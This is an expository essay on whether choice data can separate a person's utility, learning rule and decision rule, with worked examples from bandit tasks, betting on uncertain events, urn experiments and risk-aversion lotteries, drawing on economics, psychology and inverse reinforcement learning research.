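# Inferring utility, learning rule and decision rule from human behaviour

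## Utility, learning rule and decision rule, and when choices reveal them

Economists, psychologists and machine learning researchers all try to infer what people want from what they do. Economists have worked on this problem at least since Paul Samuelson's first paper on revealed preference in 1938. Psychologists face it when they fit models of learning to choices in the laboratory. In machine learning it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding a numerical reward that would explain someone's behaviour.

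A person's choice depends on a utility function (how much each outcome is worth to the person), a learning rule (how experience changes the person's beliefs about, or values for, the available options) and a decision rule (how utilities and beliefs turn into a choice, including any randomness). This makes it difficult to infer what people want from what they choose. Someone who keeps ordering the worse of two dishes may simply like it, may have given too much weight to one evening when the better dish was badly cooked, or may hardly look at the menu.

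Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, set out a general framework with a utility function, a rule that turns observations into internal beliefs, and a rule that turns beliefs into actions. They also note that an observer who assumes nothing about how the person plans can infer nothing useful from behaviour, which has been formally proved. Some assumptions are therefore unavoidable, and it matters which ones can be checked against the data.

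### One person, two options

Suppose a person chooses again and again between two buttons, A and B, and learns by trial and error what they pay. Psychologists call this a two-armed bandit task, and Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, describe the standard way of analysing it. The person holds a value Q for each button, which is the utility the person expects from pressing it. After each press, the value of that button moves:

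Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

Here r is the reward received, such as 1 for a win and 0 for nothing. The reward strength ρ is the utility the person gets from one unit of reward. The term in brackets is the gap between outcome and expectation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap added to the expectation.

The softmax rule then turns values into a choice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

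The logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is β times A's value minus B's. The choice sensitivity β determines how strongly this difference affects the choice. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either button, and at a very high β the person nearly always chooses the one with the higher value.

In this small model each component has one parameter: ρ for utility, α for learning and β for the decision. A component is identified if only one value of its parameter fits the behaviour, given unlimited data and the stated assumptions. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the term "identification", stresses that the question of identification comes before any estimation. The question is whether someone who knew everything that this kind of data could ever show would know the parameter. The answer can depend on the kind of data, since a parameter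 that choices between A and B leave undetermined may be easy to determine from choices between other things.

### Learning rate and choice sensitivity: a shortage of data

Suppose the values of A and B both start at zero, A always gives a reward of 1, B gives nothing, and ρ = 1. After one win, the value of A is α, and the log-odds of choosing A again are αβ (αβρ in general). A slow learner with α = 0.2 and β = 5 and a fast learner with α = 0.5 and β = 2 both have log-odds of 1, so both choose A with probability 73%. An observer who saw only choices made after a single win could not tell slow learning with steady choice from fast learning with erratic choice.

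After a second win, the two learners' log-odds no longer match. The slow learner's value for A rises from 0.2 to 0.36, which gives log-odds of 1.8, and the fast learner's rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which gives 1.5.

| Wins on A so far | Slow learner (α = 0.2, β = 5) chooses A | Fast learner (α = 0.5, β = 2) chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 92% | 85% |
| 10 | 99% | 88% |

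So α and β are identified, because the learning rate α sets how quickly the preference for A builds up and β (with ρ) sets the level at which it stops. But the gap after two wins is only about four percentage points. If the true figure is 86%, the share of A choices in a sample of n has a standard error of about 0.35/√n, so the gap reaches two standard errors when the sample has roughly 300 choices, all made after exactly two wins. One person with one pair of buttons makes about one such choice before the third win, so the experimenter needs hundreds of fresh starts.

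Parameters like these are weakly identified, which means that unlimited data would separate them but samples of realistic size barely can. The difficulty of separating them depends on the design as well as the sample. After ten wins, for example, the gap is eleven points, and a few dozen choices are enough to tell the two people apart. The calculation understates the difficulty, because it compares two fully specified people, whereas a researcher who estimates α and β together has to rule out every combination in between. Lewbel warns that when many parameter combinations fit almost equally well, the usual formulas for standard errors become unreliable, so the reported precision may also be wrong.

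Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, fitted a learning model with the same value update to 392 experimental sessions. Their estimates of learning rate and reward strength had a correlation of −0.41 across sessions, which they attribute at least partly to the way a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other. Researchers can measure how much this affects estimates in a given task by simulating choices from known parameters and checking whether estimation returns them, which is called a parameter recovery study.

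### Reward strength and choice sensitivity: an exact confusion

With ρ and β the situation is different. Define q = Q/ρ, the value of a button measured in units of reward instead of units of utility. Dividing the update rule by ρ gives

q ← q + α(r − q)

and the log-odds of choosing A become βρ(q_A − q_B). The path of q depends only on the learning rate and on the rewards that arrived. Reward strength and choice sensitivity appear nowhere except in the product βρ, on the first trial and on the thousandth, whatever the buttons pay.

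Suppose two people, Ida and Karl, both learn at a rate of α = 0.2. Ida gets 1 unit of utility from a win and has a choice sensitivity of 5. Karl gets 5 units from the same win and has a choice sensitivity of 1. After one win, Ida values A at 0.2 and Karl values it at 1, but both have log-odds of 1 of choosing A. After two wins, both have log-odds of 1.8. Every possible sequence of choices is as probable for Ida as for Karl, which is what it means for two models to be observationally equivalent. No number of choices can therefore distinguish them.

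The product itself is identified. A function of the parameters can be identified when the parameters are not, as *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2021) points out in a general setting. The learning rate is identified as well. van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, derive both facts for this same model, and observe that fixing α in advance does nothing to help separate the other two. (They print the identified quantity as a ratio of choice sensitivity to reward weight. Substituting the rescaled values into the softmax rule gives the product.)

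Researchers normally handle this by normalisation, which means fixing a quantity by convention because no choice depends on it. Most set ρ = 1 and estimate β, while some set β = 1 and estimate ρ. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits one family of models of each kind to the same task. The convention is much like a choice of units, and the units affect the estimates. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge note that β scales with the range of the values. If researchers record a win as 100 points instead of 1 and keep ρ at 1, the estimated β falls to a hundredth of its previous value, even though the person has not changed.

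A normalisation can become a real assumption unnoticed, as soon as some choice depends on it. For example, a researcher might leave both β and ρ free but start every value at 0.5, on the plausible grounds that the person begins undecided. Once some of the person's choices have been rewarded and others have not, β and ρ can be estimated separately, but only because the assumed starting value sets the unit of utility. If that value is wrong, both estimates are wrong. Prior distributions in a Bayesian analysis have a similar effect. A program with a prior for each parameter will report an estimate of each, but the split between them comes from the priors.

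Lewbel gives a cleaner example from economics, a survey that asks people whether they would pay more than a certain number of dollars for a product. Researchers usually set the scale of a model of yes-or-no choices by an arbitrary convention, and that works for predicting the answers. But to estimate how many dollars people would pay, the researcher needs the one scale in which a dollar of price counts as a dollar. The prices in the survey determine that scale.

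### When an assumption is false

Misspecification means estimating one component while holding a false assumption about another. The fast learner above has α = 0.5 and β = 2. If an observer assumes α = 0.2 and estimates only β from choices after one win, the estimate is β = 5, two and a half times the true value. The error in the learning rule biases the estimate of the decision rule, even though the model fits those choices perfectly.

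This mistake makes the estimate of β change with experience. The same observer would estimate a β of about 4.2 from choices after two wins, and about 2 from choices after a long run of wins. Since β should be constant under the model, this downward drift is a sign that something in the model is wrong, though not necessarily the learning rate. If the observer assumes ρ = 1 for Karl, whose true ρ is 5, the estimate of β is 5 instead of 1 at every stage and in every sample, so no test on these choices could expose the mistake.

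Whether an undetectable mistake does harm depends on what the observer wants to know. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies how wrong an inferred reward can be when the assumed model of the person is slightly off. If the person follows the softmax rule, the observer can assume any value of β, because a wrong value scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor and doesn't change how they rank possible behaviours. But small errors about how the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to, can in principle make the inferred reward very wrong.

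### What depends on the split

When several parameter settings fit every choice equally well, a normalisation picks one of them by convention. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, tests whether this is harmless by computing the quantity of interest under each setting. If the quantity is always the same, the normalisation is harmless. If it differs, the data cannot identify it, and any single value reported for it comes from the convention.

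The observer can make some predictions without knowing the split. Doubling the payment from A, for example, doubles the log-odds for both Ida and Karl. But the observer needs the split whenever a change sets one component to a given level instead of multiplying it. Suppose both have fully learned that A pays 1, choose it 99% of the time, and are then put under time pressure. If the pressure halves everyone's choice sensitivity, both choose A 92% of the time. If it instead brings everyone down to a sensitivity of 1, Ida chooses A 73% of the time and Karl still chooses it 99% of the time.

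Weakly identified parameters can mislead in the same way when there is little data. Suppose the slow learner and the fast learner both come to value A at 1, and A then stops producing wins. After three presses without a win, the slow learner still chooses A 93% of the time and the fast learner 56%. An observer who saw their choices only after a single win would have no reason to expect any difference.

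Judgements of welfare are more at risk of error, because they concern utility itself, but an observer can often still compare utilities within one person. If the buttons sometimes give coffee and sometimes dollars, the choices identify β times how strongly the person values each. Dividing one by the other cancels β and gives the value of a coffee to this person in dollars. Gao shows the same cancellation in the standard logit model of consumer demand, where a change in welfare measured in money does not depend on the normalisation.

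Levels of utility and percentage changes in it depend on where zero is set. That zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to the utility of both options doesn't change softmax choices. Gao compares a percentage change in welfare to a percentage change in temperature. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in Kelvin.

This problem is worst for comparisons between people. Suppose that one person's choices give βρ = 5, another's give 2.5, and there is one prize to hand out. Fixing ρ at 1 for everybody implies that the two enjoy a win equally and the second person chooses more erratically. If β is fixed at 1 instead, they choose equally carefully and the first person enjoys a win twice as much. I do not think either convention is a finding, but only the second gives a reason to prefer the first person for the prize.

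Psychologists run into this problem when they explain differences between people. Van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 participants with a model of detecting a faint signal in noise, which has a signal strength, a noise level and a threshold for reporting a signal. In the simulated data, the threshold correlated with an outside factor, which could represent a personality score. When they fixed the noise level at 1 for every participant, they recovered this correlation. When they fixed the signal strength instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the noise level. Researchers cannot use goodness of fit to choose between the two conventions. The results are consistent if one reads each parameter as a ratio to the fixed one, but van Maanen and Miletić observe that published papers often skip this step.

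As a partial remedy, they suggest fixing only the group's average and letting individuals vary around it. This is more realistic than assuming everyone is the same in one respect. But in the two-button model, each person's choices still reveal only that person's βρ, so the distribution assumed for the group would determine how much of the variation between people is attributed to enjoyment and how much to steadiness.

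In research on depression, one result has two possible explanations. In the data that Huys and colleagues analysed, participants judged whether a cartoon face had a long or a short mouth, and correct answers for one of the two were rewarded more often. Most people drift towards the more often rewarded answer when unsure. Huys and colleagues found that people with more anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, had a lower reward strength ρ, but they found no such link with learning rate. Their model had no separate β, which amounts to setting it to 1, and they note that β could substitute exactly for ρ, so insensitivity to reward might be mistaken for a tendency to explore.

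In their review *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, Robinson and Chase (2017) cite the same analysis as evidence that anhedonia makes choices noisier, but they grant that value and noise are "two sides of the same coin" in the softmax rule. Weak enjoyment and noisy choice are different explanations of an illness. Huys and colleagues mention that they may also differ in their underlying brain chemistry, and that noradrenaline is a candidate cause of the noise.

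Other disagreements in this field are easier to resolve. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* reports that among depressed participants, greater anhedonia went with a lower learning rate and a higher sensitivity to outcomes, nearly the reverse of the earlier result. The tasks and samples differ, and larger experiments with better designs could settle which result is right, because learning rate and reward strength affect choices differently. A thousand more sessions with the cartoon faces would make the estimate of βρ more precise but would not distinguish weak enjoyment from noisy choice.

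## Bets and urn experiments: what people believe and what they want

Economists usually measure what a person believes by offering bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. This assumes that $100 is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987, describes a case where this kind of assumption fails. A man's wife is gravely ill, and someone offers him bets on whether she will survive.

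Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, adds a reason to care about the answer. Suppose the husband is a surgeon who knows the operation his wife needs, and she wants his honest opinion of her chances before she agrees to it. She wants to know the belief behind his bets and has no interest in predicting the bets themselves.

### Two husbands who bet alike

Suppose the husband thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of surviving. If she dies he will enjoy everything less, so a dollar is worth 2 units of utility to him if she lives and 1 if she dies. A bet that pays x dollars if she lives and y dollars if she dies has an expected utility of

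½ × 2x + ½ × 1y = x + y/2

Now take a second husband, who thinks the chance is 2/3 and for whom a dollar is worth 1.5 units either way. His expected utility for the same bet is

⅔ × 1.5x + ⅓ × 1.5y = x + y/2

The two men value every bet identically. Each is indifferent between $10 if the wife lives and $20 if she dies, and if their choices are noisy, they are noisy in the same way. The wife therefore cannot learn from any series of bets whether her husband puts her chance of surviving at 1/2 or 2/3.

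Economists call this state-dependent utility: the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world comes about. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, states the general result. Take any set of beliefs that gives every state some probability above zero. It will fit the person's bets perfectly if the utility in each state is multiplied by

(true probability of the state) / (assumed probability of the state)

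The husband's bets also fit a 10% belief that his wife will survive, with a dollar worth 10 units to him if she lives and 5/9 of a unit if she dies. Bets identify only the product of a state's probability and the value of a dollar in that state, much as the two-button task identified only the product of choice sensitivity and reward strength. Economists face the same problem when they infer patience from saving without knowing what people expect of the future. The bets also don't show how much the husband wants his wife to live, because none of them affects whether she does.

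An observer can detect some forms of state-dependent utility from bets. Suppose the husband thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of dying, and grief would make him cautious, so that x dollars are worth x units to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives, such as a very quick recovery. With a prize of $100, the bet on quick recovery is worth 10 units and the bet on death is worth 5. With a prize of $9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. He seems to think death is less likely than a quick recovery when the prize is large, and more likely when it is small, which shows that something other than belief is affecting his bets.

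### Savage's assumption

Savage's 1954 theorem is the standard basis for inferring beliefs from choices. If a person's preferences among bets meet certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a utility function and a unique probability for each event. One condition, which the cautious husband violates, is that changing the size of the prize never changes which of two events the person would rather bet on.

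The husband with a belief of 1/2 and a halved enjoyment of money meets all the conditions, but the theorem assigns him a belief of 2/3. The probability is unique only if money has the same utility in every state. Savage's conditions guarantee that some description of this kind fits the choices, but not that it is the true one, and Baccelli complains that decision theorists often overstate the theorem on this point. A husband so devastated by his wife's death that money would mean nothing to him also meets every condition. He would give up nothing for a prize payable on her death, so the theorem assigns her death a probability of zero, whatever he believes.

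Savage responded by describing the outcomes more fully, as "$50 and she lives" or "$50 and she dies". These can differ in value without any state-dependence. But the theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that delivers "$50 and she lives" if she dies. In a passage that Tsakas quotes from the letters, Savage calls the problem serious but says he is "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

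Many theorists have also accepted that different combinations of belief and utility can fit the same bets, because every combination that fits predicts the same bets. Assuming that utility is state-independent is a harmless normalisation for predicting bets. It becomes a substantive assumption when someone wants to know the belief for another purpose, as the wife does.

### Ramsey's coin and impossible choices

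A way of separating belief from utility already existed. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed to measure beliefs with the help of "ethically neutral" propositions, meaning ones whose truth the person does not care about in itself. The fall of a coin is a natural candidate. Suppose that someone prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 but is indifferent between "1 if heads, 2 if tails" and "2 if heads, 1 if tails". Writing b for the person's belief in heads and u for utility, this means

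b × u(1) + (1 − b) × u(2) = b × u(2) + (1 − b) × u(1)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explains that b must then be 1/2. Neutrality matters because it lets outcome 1 have the same utility after heads as after tails.

The observer can use such a coin to measure utilities. Suppose it offers the first husband a choice between two gambles. In the first, his wife lives and he gets $10 if the coin lands heads, and she dies and he gets nothing if it lands tails. In the second, she lives and he gets nothing on heads, and she dies and he gets $20 on tails. He is indifferent, which shows that $10 is worth as much to him if she lives as $20 if she dies. Since he is also indifferent between ordinary bets of $10 on her survival and $20 on her death, the observer can correctly infer that he gives her a 1/2 chance of survival.

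The coin toss would have to determine whether his wife lives. Nobody can offer him that, so he can only say what he would prefer. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proved a theorem that similarly uses lotteries with stated probabilities over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". These probabilities replace the husband's own beliefs, so his answers depend only on his utility. Baccelli points out that some of the comparisons could not be choices even in principle, because they compare an outcome in which she is certain to survive with one in which she is certain to die.

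Baccelli does not think Ramsey's approach solves the problem either. If every outcome includes the wife's fate, the theory cannot express the idea that the same $50 is worth more in one state than in another, and if outcomes leave her fate out, the original confusion returns. Philosophers have also questioned whether neutral propositions exist, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that does not need them. Baccelli concludes more broadly that when people cannot influence an event, their choices alone will never reveal their beliefs about it.

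### Asking about something else

Tsakas proposes a method that uses only ordinary bets. In his example, a man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. A dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, so she will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumed state-independent utility would infer that she puts his chance of recovery at 90%. A standard scoring rule, which pays her more the closer her stated probability is to what happens, does not solve the problem, because her best report is also 90%.

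The method asks her about something in which she has no stake. Suppose that her husband has entered a drug trial, with a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. The observer elicits two beliefs from her with ordinary bets: how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. She answers 12.5% and 75%. These have to average out to the known 50%, so if R is her overall probability that he recovers,

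0.125R + 0.75(1 − R) = 0.5

which gives R = 40%. The probability that he both has the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.125 × 0.4 = 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives her belief that he will recover on the placebo, which is the 10% she started with.

The method works only if the placebo leaves her original belief unchanged and the drug makes some difference. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she must also not care whether he had the drug. That would fail if the drug had lasting side effects, for instance. No choice can test this last assumption, so the method does not really refute Baccelli. It replaces an implausible assumption with one that the observer can make plausible by choosing the question well. Where there is no trial, Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted a recovery, and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan.

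The method is useful in research on wishful thinking. If an expert put the husband's chances at 10% and the wife reported 90%, a psychologist might conclude that she was deceiving herself, when she was only responding sensibly to the payments.

She also has to reason by Bayes' rule, the formula for how evidence should change a probability. If she underreacted and answered 25% and 65%, the method would put her belief at 19% instead of 10%. Tsakas suggests correcting for such errors with separate data on how people update.

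### When utility is the same in every state

Even if Savage's assumption is true, separating beliefs from utilities can take a great deal of data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows this with a simulated decision-maker who chooses by the softmax rule among options with three possible outcomes. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The observer has to estimate the utility of the middle outcome and the decision-maker's beliefs, which depend on five features of each option through unknown weights.

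Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, and different combinations of the two can give similar expected utilities. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1, the middle 0.5 and the worst 0. If a person gives them chances of 20%, 60% and 20%, the expected utility is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the middle outcome has utility 0.75 and the chances are 20%, 40% and 40%. With many options, a change in utility can no longer be offset exactly by changes in beliefs, because the same utility applies to every option. In Helzner's main design, the beliefs are identified, at least in the sense that no nearby values fit equally well. Even so, the simulated choices gave good estimates of choice sensitivity but barely narrowed down either beliefs or utilities.

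Helzner's remedy is to add choices between lotteries with stated probabilities, so beliefs play no part. He proves that a sufficiently varied set of lotteries identifies the utilities. In practice, a mix of 25 lottery choices and 25 choices under uncertainty narrowed the interval for the utilities by only about 0.8% compared with 50 choices under uncertainty, and did not measurably reduce the error. But the lotteries were not designed to identify the utilities. Helzner suggests that a better test would offer a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. This choice would directly show whether the middle outcome's utility is above or below 0.5.

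### Guessing the urn

Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing an event that nobody cares about and paying the same prize whichever way it turns out. In experiments that Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether published in 1995, students in California saw two bingo cages. Two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B carried the letter N. A random device chose one of the cages, with a known chance of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 that it was A. The students saw six balls drawn with replacement from the chosen cage and said which cage they thought it was. Some could win $10 for a correct answer. The students got no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to learn the task.

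If the two cages are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives cage A a 58% chance when four of the six balls drawn are N, and a 41% chance when three are. Someone who wants to be right should therefore choose A after four or more N balls. The goal is known, and the question is how people combine the evidence with the prior, the known chance of A before any balls are drawn.

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed these data along with later experiments, mainly to compare people with versions of ChatGPT. Their model has two parts. The first is the learning rule, which gives the person's belief b that the cage is A:

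log(b / (1 − b)) = c + w_E × log(evidence ratio) + w_P × log(prior odds)

The evidence ratio is the probability of the draws from A divided by their probability from B. A Bayesian has c = 0 and both weights equal to 1. If w_E is larger than w_P, the person gives too much weight to the evidence relative to the prior, which psychologists associate with the representativeness heuristic. The opposite error is called conservatism. The second part is the softmax rule, in which the value of naming a cage is the prize times the belief that it is the right one:

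log-odds of choosing A = βρ(2b − 1)

ρ is the utility of being right. As in the two-button task, the choices identify only the product βρ, and Mu and colleagues set ρ = 1. The paid students' choices looked less noisy than the unpaid students', but Mu and colleagues warn that this may be only because the paid students had more to gain.

Suppose first that there is no noise, so the person always names the cage they believe is more probable. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number makes every belief more or less extreme but never moves one across 50%, so every choice stays the same. After four N balls, a Bayesian gives A a probability of 58%, someone with both weights at 3 gives it 73%, and someone with both weights at 0.1 gives it 51%, so all three choose A. Noiseless choices therefore fit a continuum of beliefs, only one of which is Bayesian.

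Noise in choices makes beliefs identifiable in theory, because a person with a fixed choice sensitivity β still makes some mistakes when certain of the answer, and the frequency of those mistakes reveals β. But this requires rounds in which the answer is nearly certain. In less extreme rounds, a noisy Bayesian makes almost the same choices as someone who hardly updates but acts very reliably on tiny differences in belief. The table compares a Bayesian with β = 4 and a person with both weights at 0.01 and β = 400, when the two cages are equally likely beforehand.

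| N balls out of 6 | Noisy Bayesian's belief in A | Chooses A | Weak updater's belief in A | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 66% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 5 | 74% | 87% | 50.3% | 89% |
| 6 | 85% | 94% | 50.4% | 97% |

Telling these two apart using draws with six N balls would take about 300 such draws, and only about one draw in twenty has six N balls. No student in California made more than 20 choices. Mu and colleagues describe a similar pair of people, whose choices differ visibly only when the prior is close to 0 or 1.

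### What the students' choices show

In the California data, whether people appear to update correctly depends on where the model puts the noise. If people calculate correctly on average but make random slips in forming a belief, the estimated weights are 1.05 on the evidence and 0.97 on the prior, and a test does not reject Bayesian updating. The size of these weights means little because the model fixes the amount of noise at 1, but it is informative that they are nearly equal. If the noise comes in when people turn beliefs into choices, the weights are 2.38 and 1.86, which suggests that people overweight the evidence. The second version fits the data much better, mainly because students made mistakes even in easy rounds. So the assumption about the decision rule changes the conclusion about the learning rule, though here the better fit is some reason to prefer the second assumption.

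The estimates became less stable when Mu and colleagues divided the 221 students into three types. When they assigned each student to the most likely type, about half the students appeared to have almost flat beliefs, close to 50% whatever they saw, and an estimated choice sensitivity above 500,000. Another 32% had nearly perfect Bayesian beliefs but much noisier choices. When they gave each student a probability of belonging to each type, the flat beliefs disappeared, and half the students appeared to put about twice as much weight on the evidence as on the prior.

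Both methods still give about the same estimate of how well the students chose, because that can be identified directly from the choices, whatever beliefs produced them. A perfect Bayesian would have named the right cage 70% of the time, and by either method the students reached about 93% of that rate. The students with the flattest estimated beliefs did best, reaching 97.5% of it.

The estimates from a later experiment with 79 students in Wisconsin show the weak identification in their standard errors, given here in brackets.

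| Share of students | Choice sensitivity β | Weight on evidence | Weight on prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 14 | 1.48 (1.91) | 1.40 (1.81) |
| 24% | 4.5 | 1.25 (0.36) | 2.27 (0.70) |
| 44% | 3.1 | 2.48 (0.67) | 1.39 (0.36) |

The first group's weights could take almost any value, but they are about equal, which is enough for nearly optimal choices. The second group is conservative, and the third overweights the evidence. When the same students faced cages with different proportions and seven draws instead of six, the estimated weights changed by more than chance would explain, so they are not fixed traits. A model that separated how people update from the problem they face should have given the same weights both times.

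The most direct way to separate noisy choice from biased belief is to ask people what they believe, as economists also do with players in games. Charles Holt and Angela Smith did this in an urn experiment published in 2009. They paid 22 subjects through a scheme in which those who understand it earn the most by reporting the probability honestly. Mu and colleagues found that 45% of these subjects gave reports that were Bayesian on average but had large random errors. The rest gave too much weight to the prior, but their random errors were less than half as large. In a second, online version, no group was Bayesian even on average.

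If the 22 subjects had chosen a cup based on their reported beliefs, the biased group would have been right more often than the Bayesian group. The Bayesians made larger errors, which would more often have put their beliefs on the wrong side of 50%.

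## Choices between lotteries: risk aversion and random error

When an experimenter states the odds of a lottery, the person has nothing to learn, so the observer only has to separate utility from the decision rule. When people instead discover the odds from their own wins and losses, learning alone can lead them to avoid risky options. Even with stated odds, separating utility from the decision rule is difficult because choices are noisy. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, notes that experiments going back to 1951 have found people changing their answer to the same lottery question, sometimes within minutes.

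Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list. On each row the person chooses between a safer and a riskier option, and the riskier one improves from row to row. People who switch to it late count as more risk-averse. To turn the choices into a number, economists fit a utility function whose curvature depends on one parameter, such as

u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax)) / a

where x is an amount of money. As a approaches 0 this becomes u(x) = x, and the person cares only about the average payment. At higher values of a, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The softmax rule then makes the log-odds of choosing the gamble β times its expected utility minus that of the safe option.

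### Two people who choose alike

Take a choice between $4 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing, with β = 1.

| a | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Utility of $4 | Expected utility of the gamble | Chooses the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 73% |
| 0.165 | $3.14 | 2.93 | 2.45 | 38% |
| 0.4 | $1.69 | 2.00 | 1.23 | 32% |
| 1 | $0.69 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 38% |
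| 5 | $0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 48% |

A person with a = 0.165 would swap the gamble for $3.14 and a person with a = 1 would swap it for 69 cents, yet both choose it 38% of the time. Someone with a = 5, who would swap it for 14 cents, seems to choose almost at random. When β is 1, no value of a brings the probability of choosing the gamble below about 32%. An observer who fixes β at 1 will therefore estimate a at about 0.38 for anyone who always takes the $4, however risk-averse that person really is.

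More varied questions can resolve this. If the sure amount is $2 instead of $4, the person with a = 0.165 chooses the gamble 68% of the time and the person with a = 1 only 41%. At the sure amount where someone chooses the gamble half the time, the two options have equal utility whatever β is, so that amount determines a. How quickly the choice frequency changes on either side of it then determines β. So a and β are identified, but only a list with sure amounts on both sides of the halfway point will separate them well, which for the person with a = 5 means offering a few cents.

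### The scale of utility

The near-random choices come from dividing by a in the utility function. This division gives everyone the same utility from the first cent, but it also limits the utility of any prize to 1/a. For the person with a = 5, the limit is 0.2, so no two options can differ in utility by enough to outweigh the noise.

Dividing by a does not affect which lottery a person prefers, so without noise it would be a harmless normalisation. If choices are noisy and everyone has the same β, it becomes an assumption that affects the predicted choice probabilities. Without the division, u(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), and the person with a = 0.165 chooses the gamble 48% of the time while the person with a = 5 chooses it 38% of the time, so the mildly risk-averse person is now the one whose choices look close to random.

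Giving each person their own β helps only partly. Wilcox fitted a similar model separately to each of 53 people from an experiment that John Hey published in 2001. Each person had made 500 choices among lotteries paying between £0 and £150. People with higher estimated risk aversion also had higher estimated choice sensitivity, and the relationship was very regular, as one would expect if β were largely correcting the scale of utility. The correction was just large enough to make the more risk-averse people more likely to choose the safe option in that experiment. Wilcox calculates that it would not do so if the same people chose among lotteries paying £100, £150 and £200.

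Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that the problem is general. Their result covers both the function above and the other standard one, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which γ measures aversion to risks proportional to the amounts involved. One lottery is riskier than another, in the sense used here, if people with low risk aversion prefer it and people with high risk aversion do not. If a model, such as the softmax rule, adds independent random errors with a fixed distribution to the utilities of two such lotteries, then above some level of risk aversion, the probability of choosing the riskier lottery increases with risk aversion.

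Even at ordinary levels of risk aversion, the probability of gambling can start to rise as risk aversion increases. In one example, the choice is between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. A person is indifferent at γ = 0.19, and the probability of gambling stops falling and starts to rise at γ = 0.75. As the payoffs grow, this turning point moves down towards the point of indifference.

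### Where the randomness comes from

Under the softmax rule, a person has fixed tastes but misjudges the utility of each option, and the typical size of the error doesn't depend on what is at stake. Wilcox proposes that the error grows with the range of utilities in view:

log-odds of the riskier option = λ × (difference in expected utility) / (utility of best outcome − utility of worst outcome)

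Here λ has the same role as β. The best and worst outcomes are those in the pair of lotteries on offer, so Wilcox calls the model contextual utility. The idea comes from perception experiments in which people confused the same musical tones more often when the experimenter presented a wider range of tones. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant now doesn't affect the predicted choices, so dividing the utility function by a makes no difference.

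Apesteguia and Ballester recommend a random-parameter model, in which the person draws a new level of risk aversion around their own average at each choice, then picks the better option without error. In the example with $4 for sure, the person gambles whenever the level drawn is below 0.082. If the draws follow a logistic distribution, the log-odds of gambling are λ(0.082 − a), where a is now the person's average risk aversion and a higher λ means the draws vary less. The table compares the three models, with λ set in each so that a risk-neutral person gambles 73% of the time.

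| a | Softmax on utility | Contextual utility | Random parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.165 | 38% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 38% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 48% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

Both alternatives make gambling rarer as risk aversion rises. Apesteguia and Ballester object that contextual utility does not guarantee this for lotteries with more than three possible outcomes, whereas their own random-parameter model always does. But that model implies that nobody ever chooses an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, and people occasionally do, so researchers often add a "tremble", a small chance that the person chooses at random. Wilcox found that contextual utility explained and predicted choices better than a random-parameter model in one well-known set of lottery data.

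The theory of risk aversion implies that a more risk-averse person accepts a smaller sure amount in place of a gamble, but it doesn't predict how often that person will choose the gamble by mistake. Each model adds its own assumption about the frequency of these mistakes.

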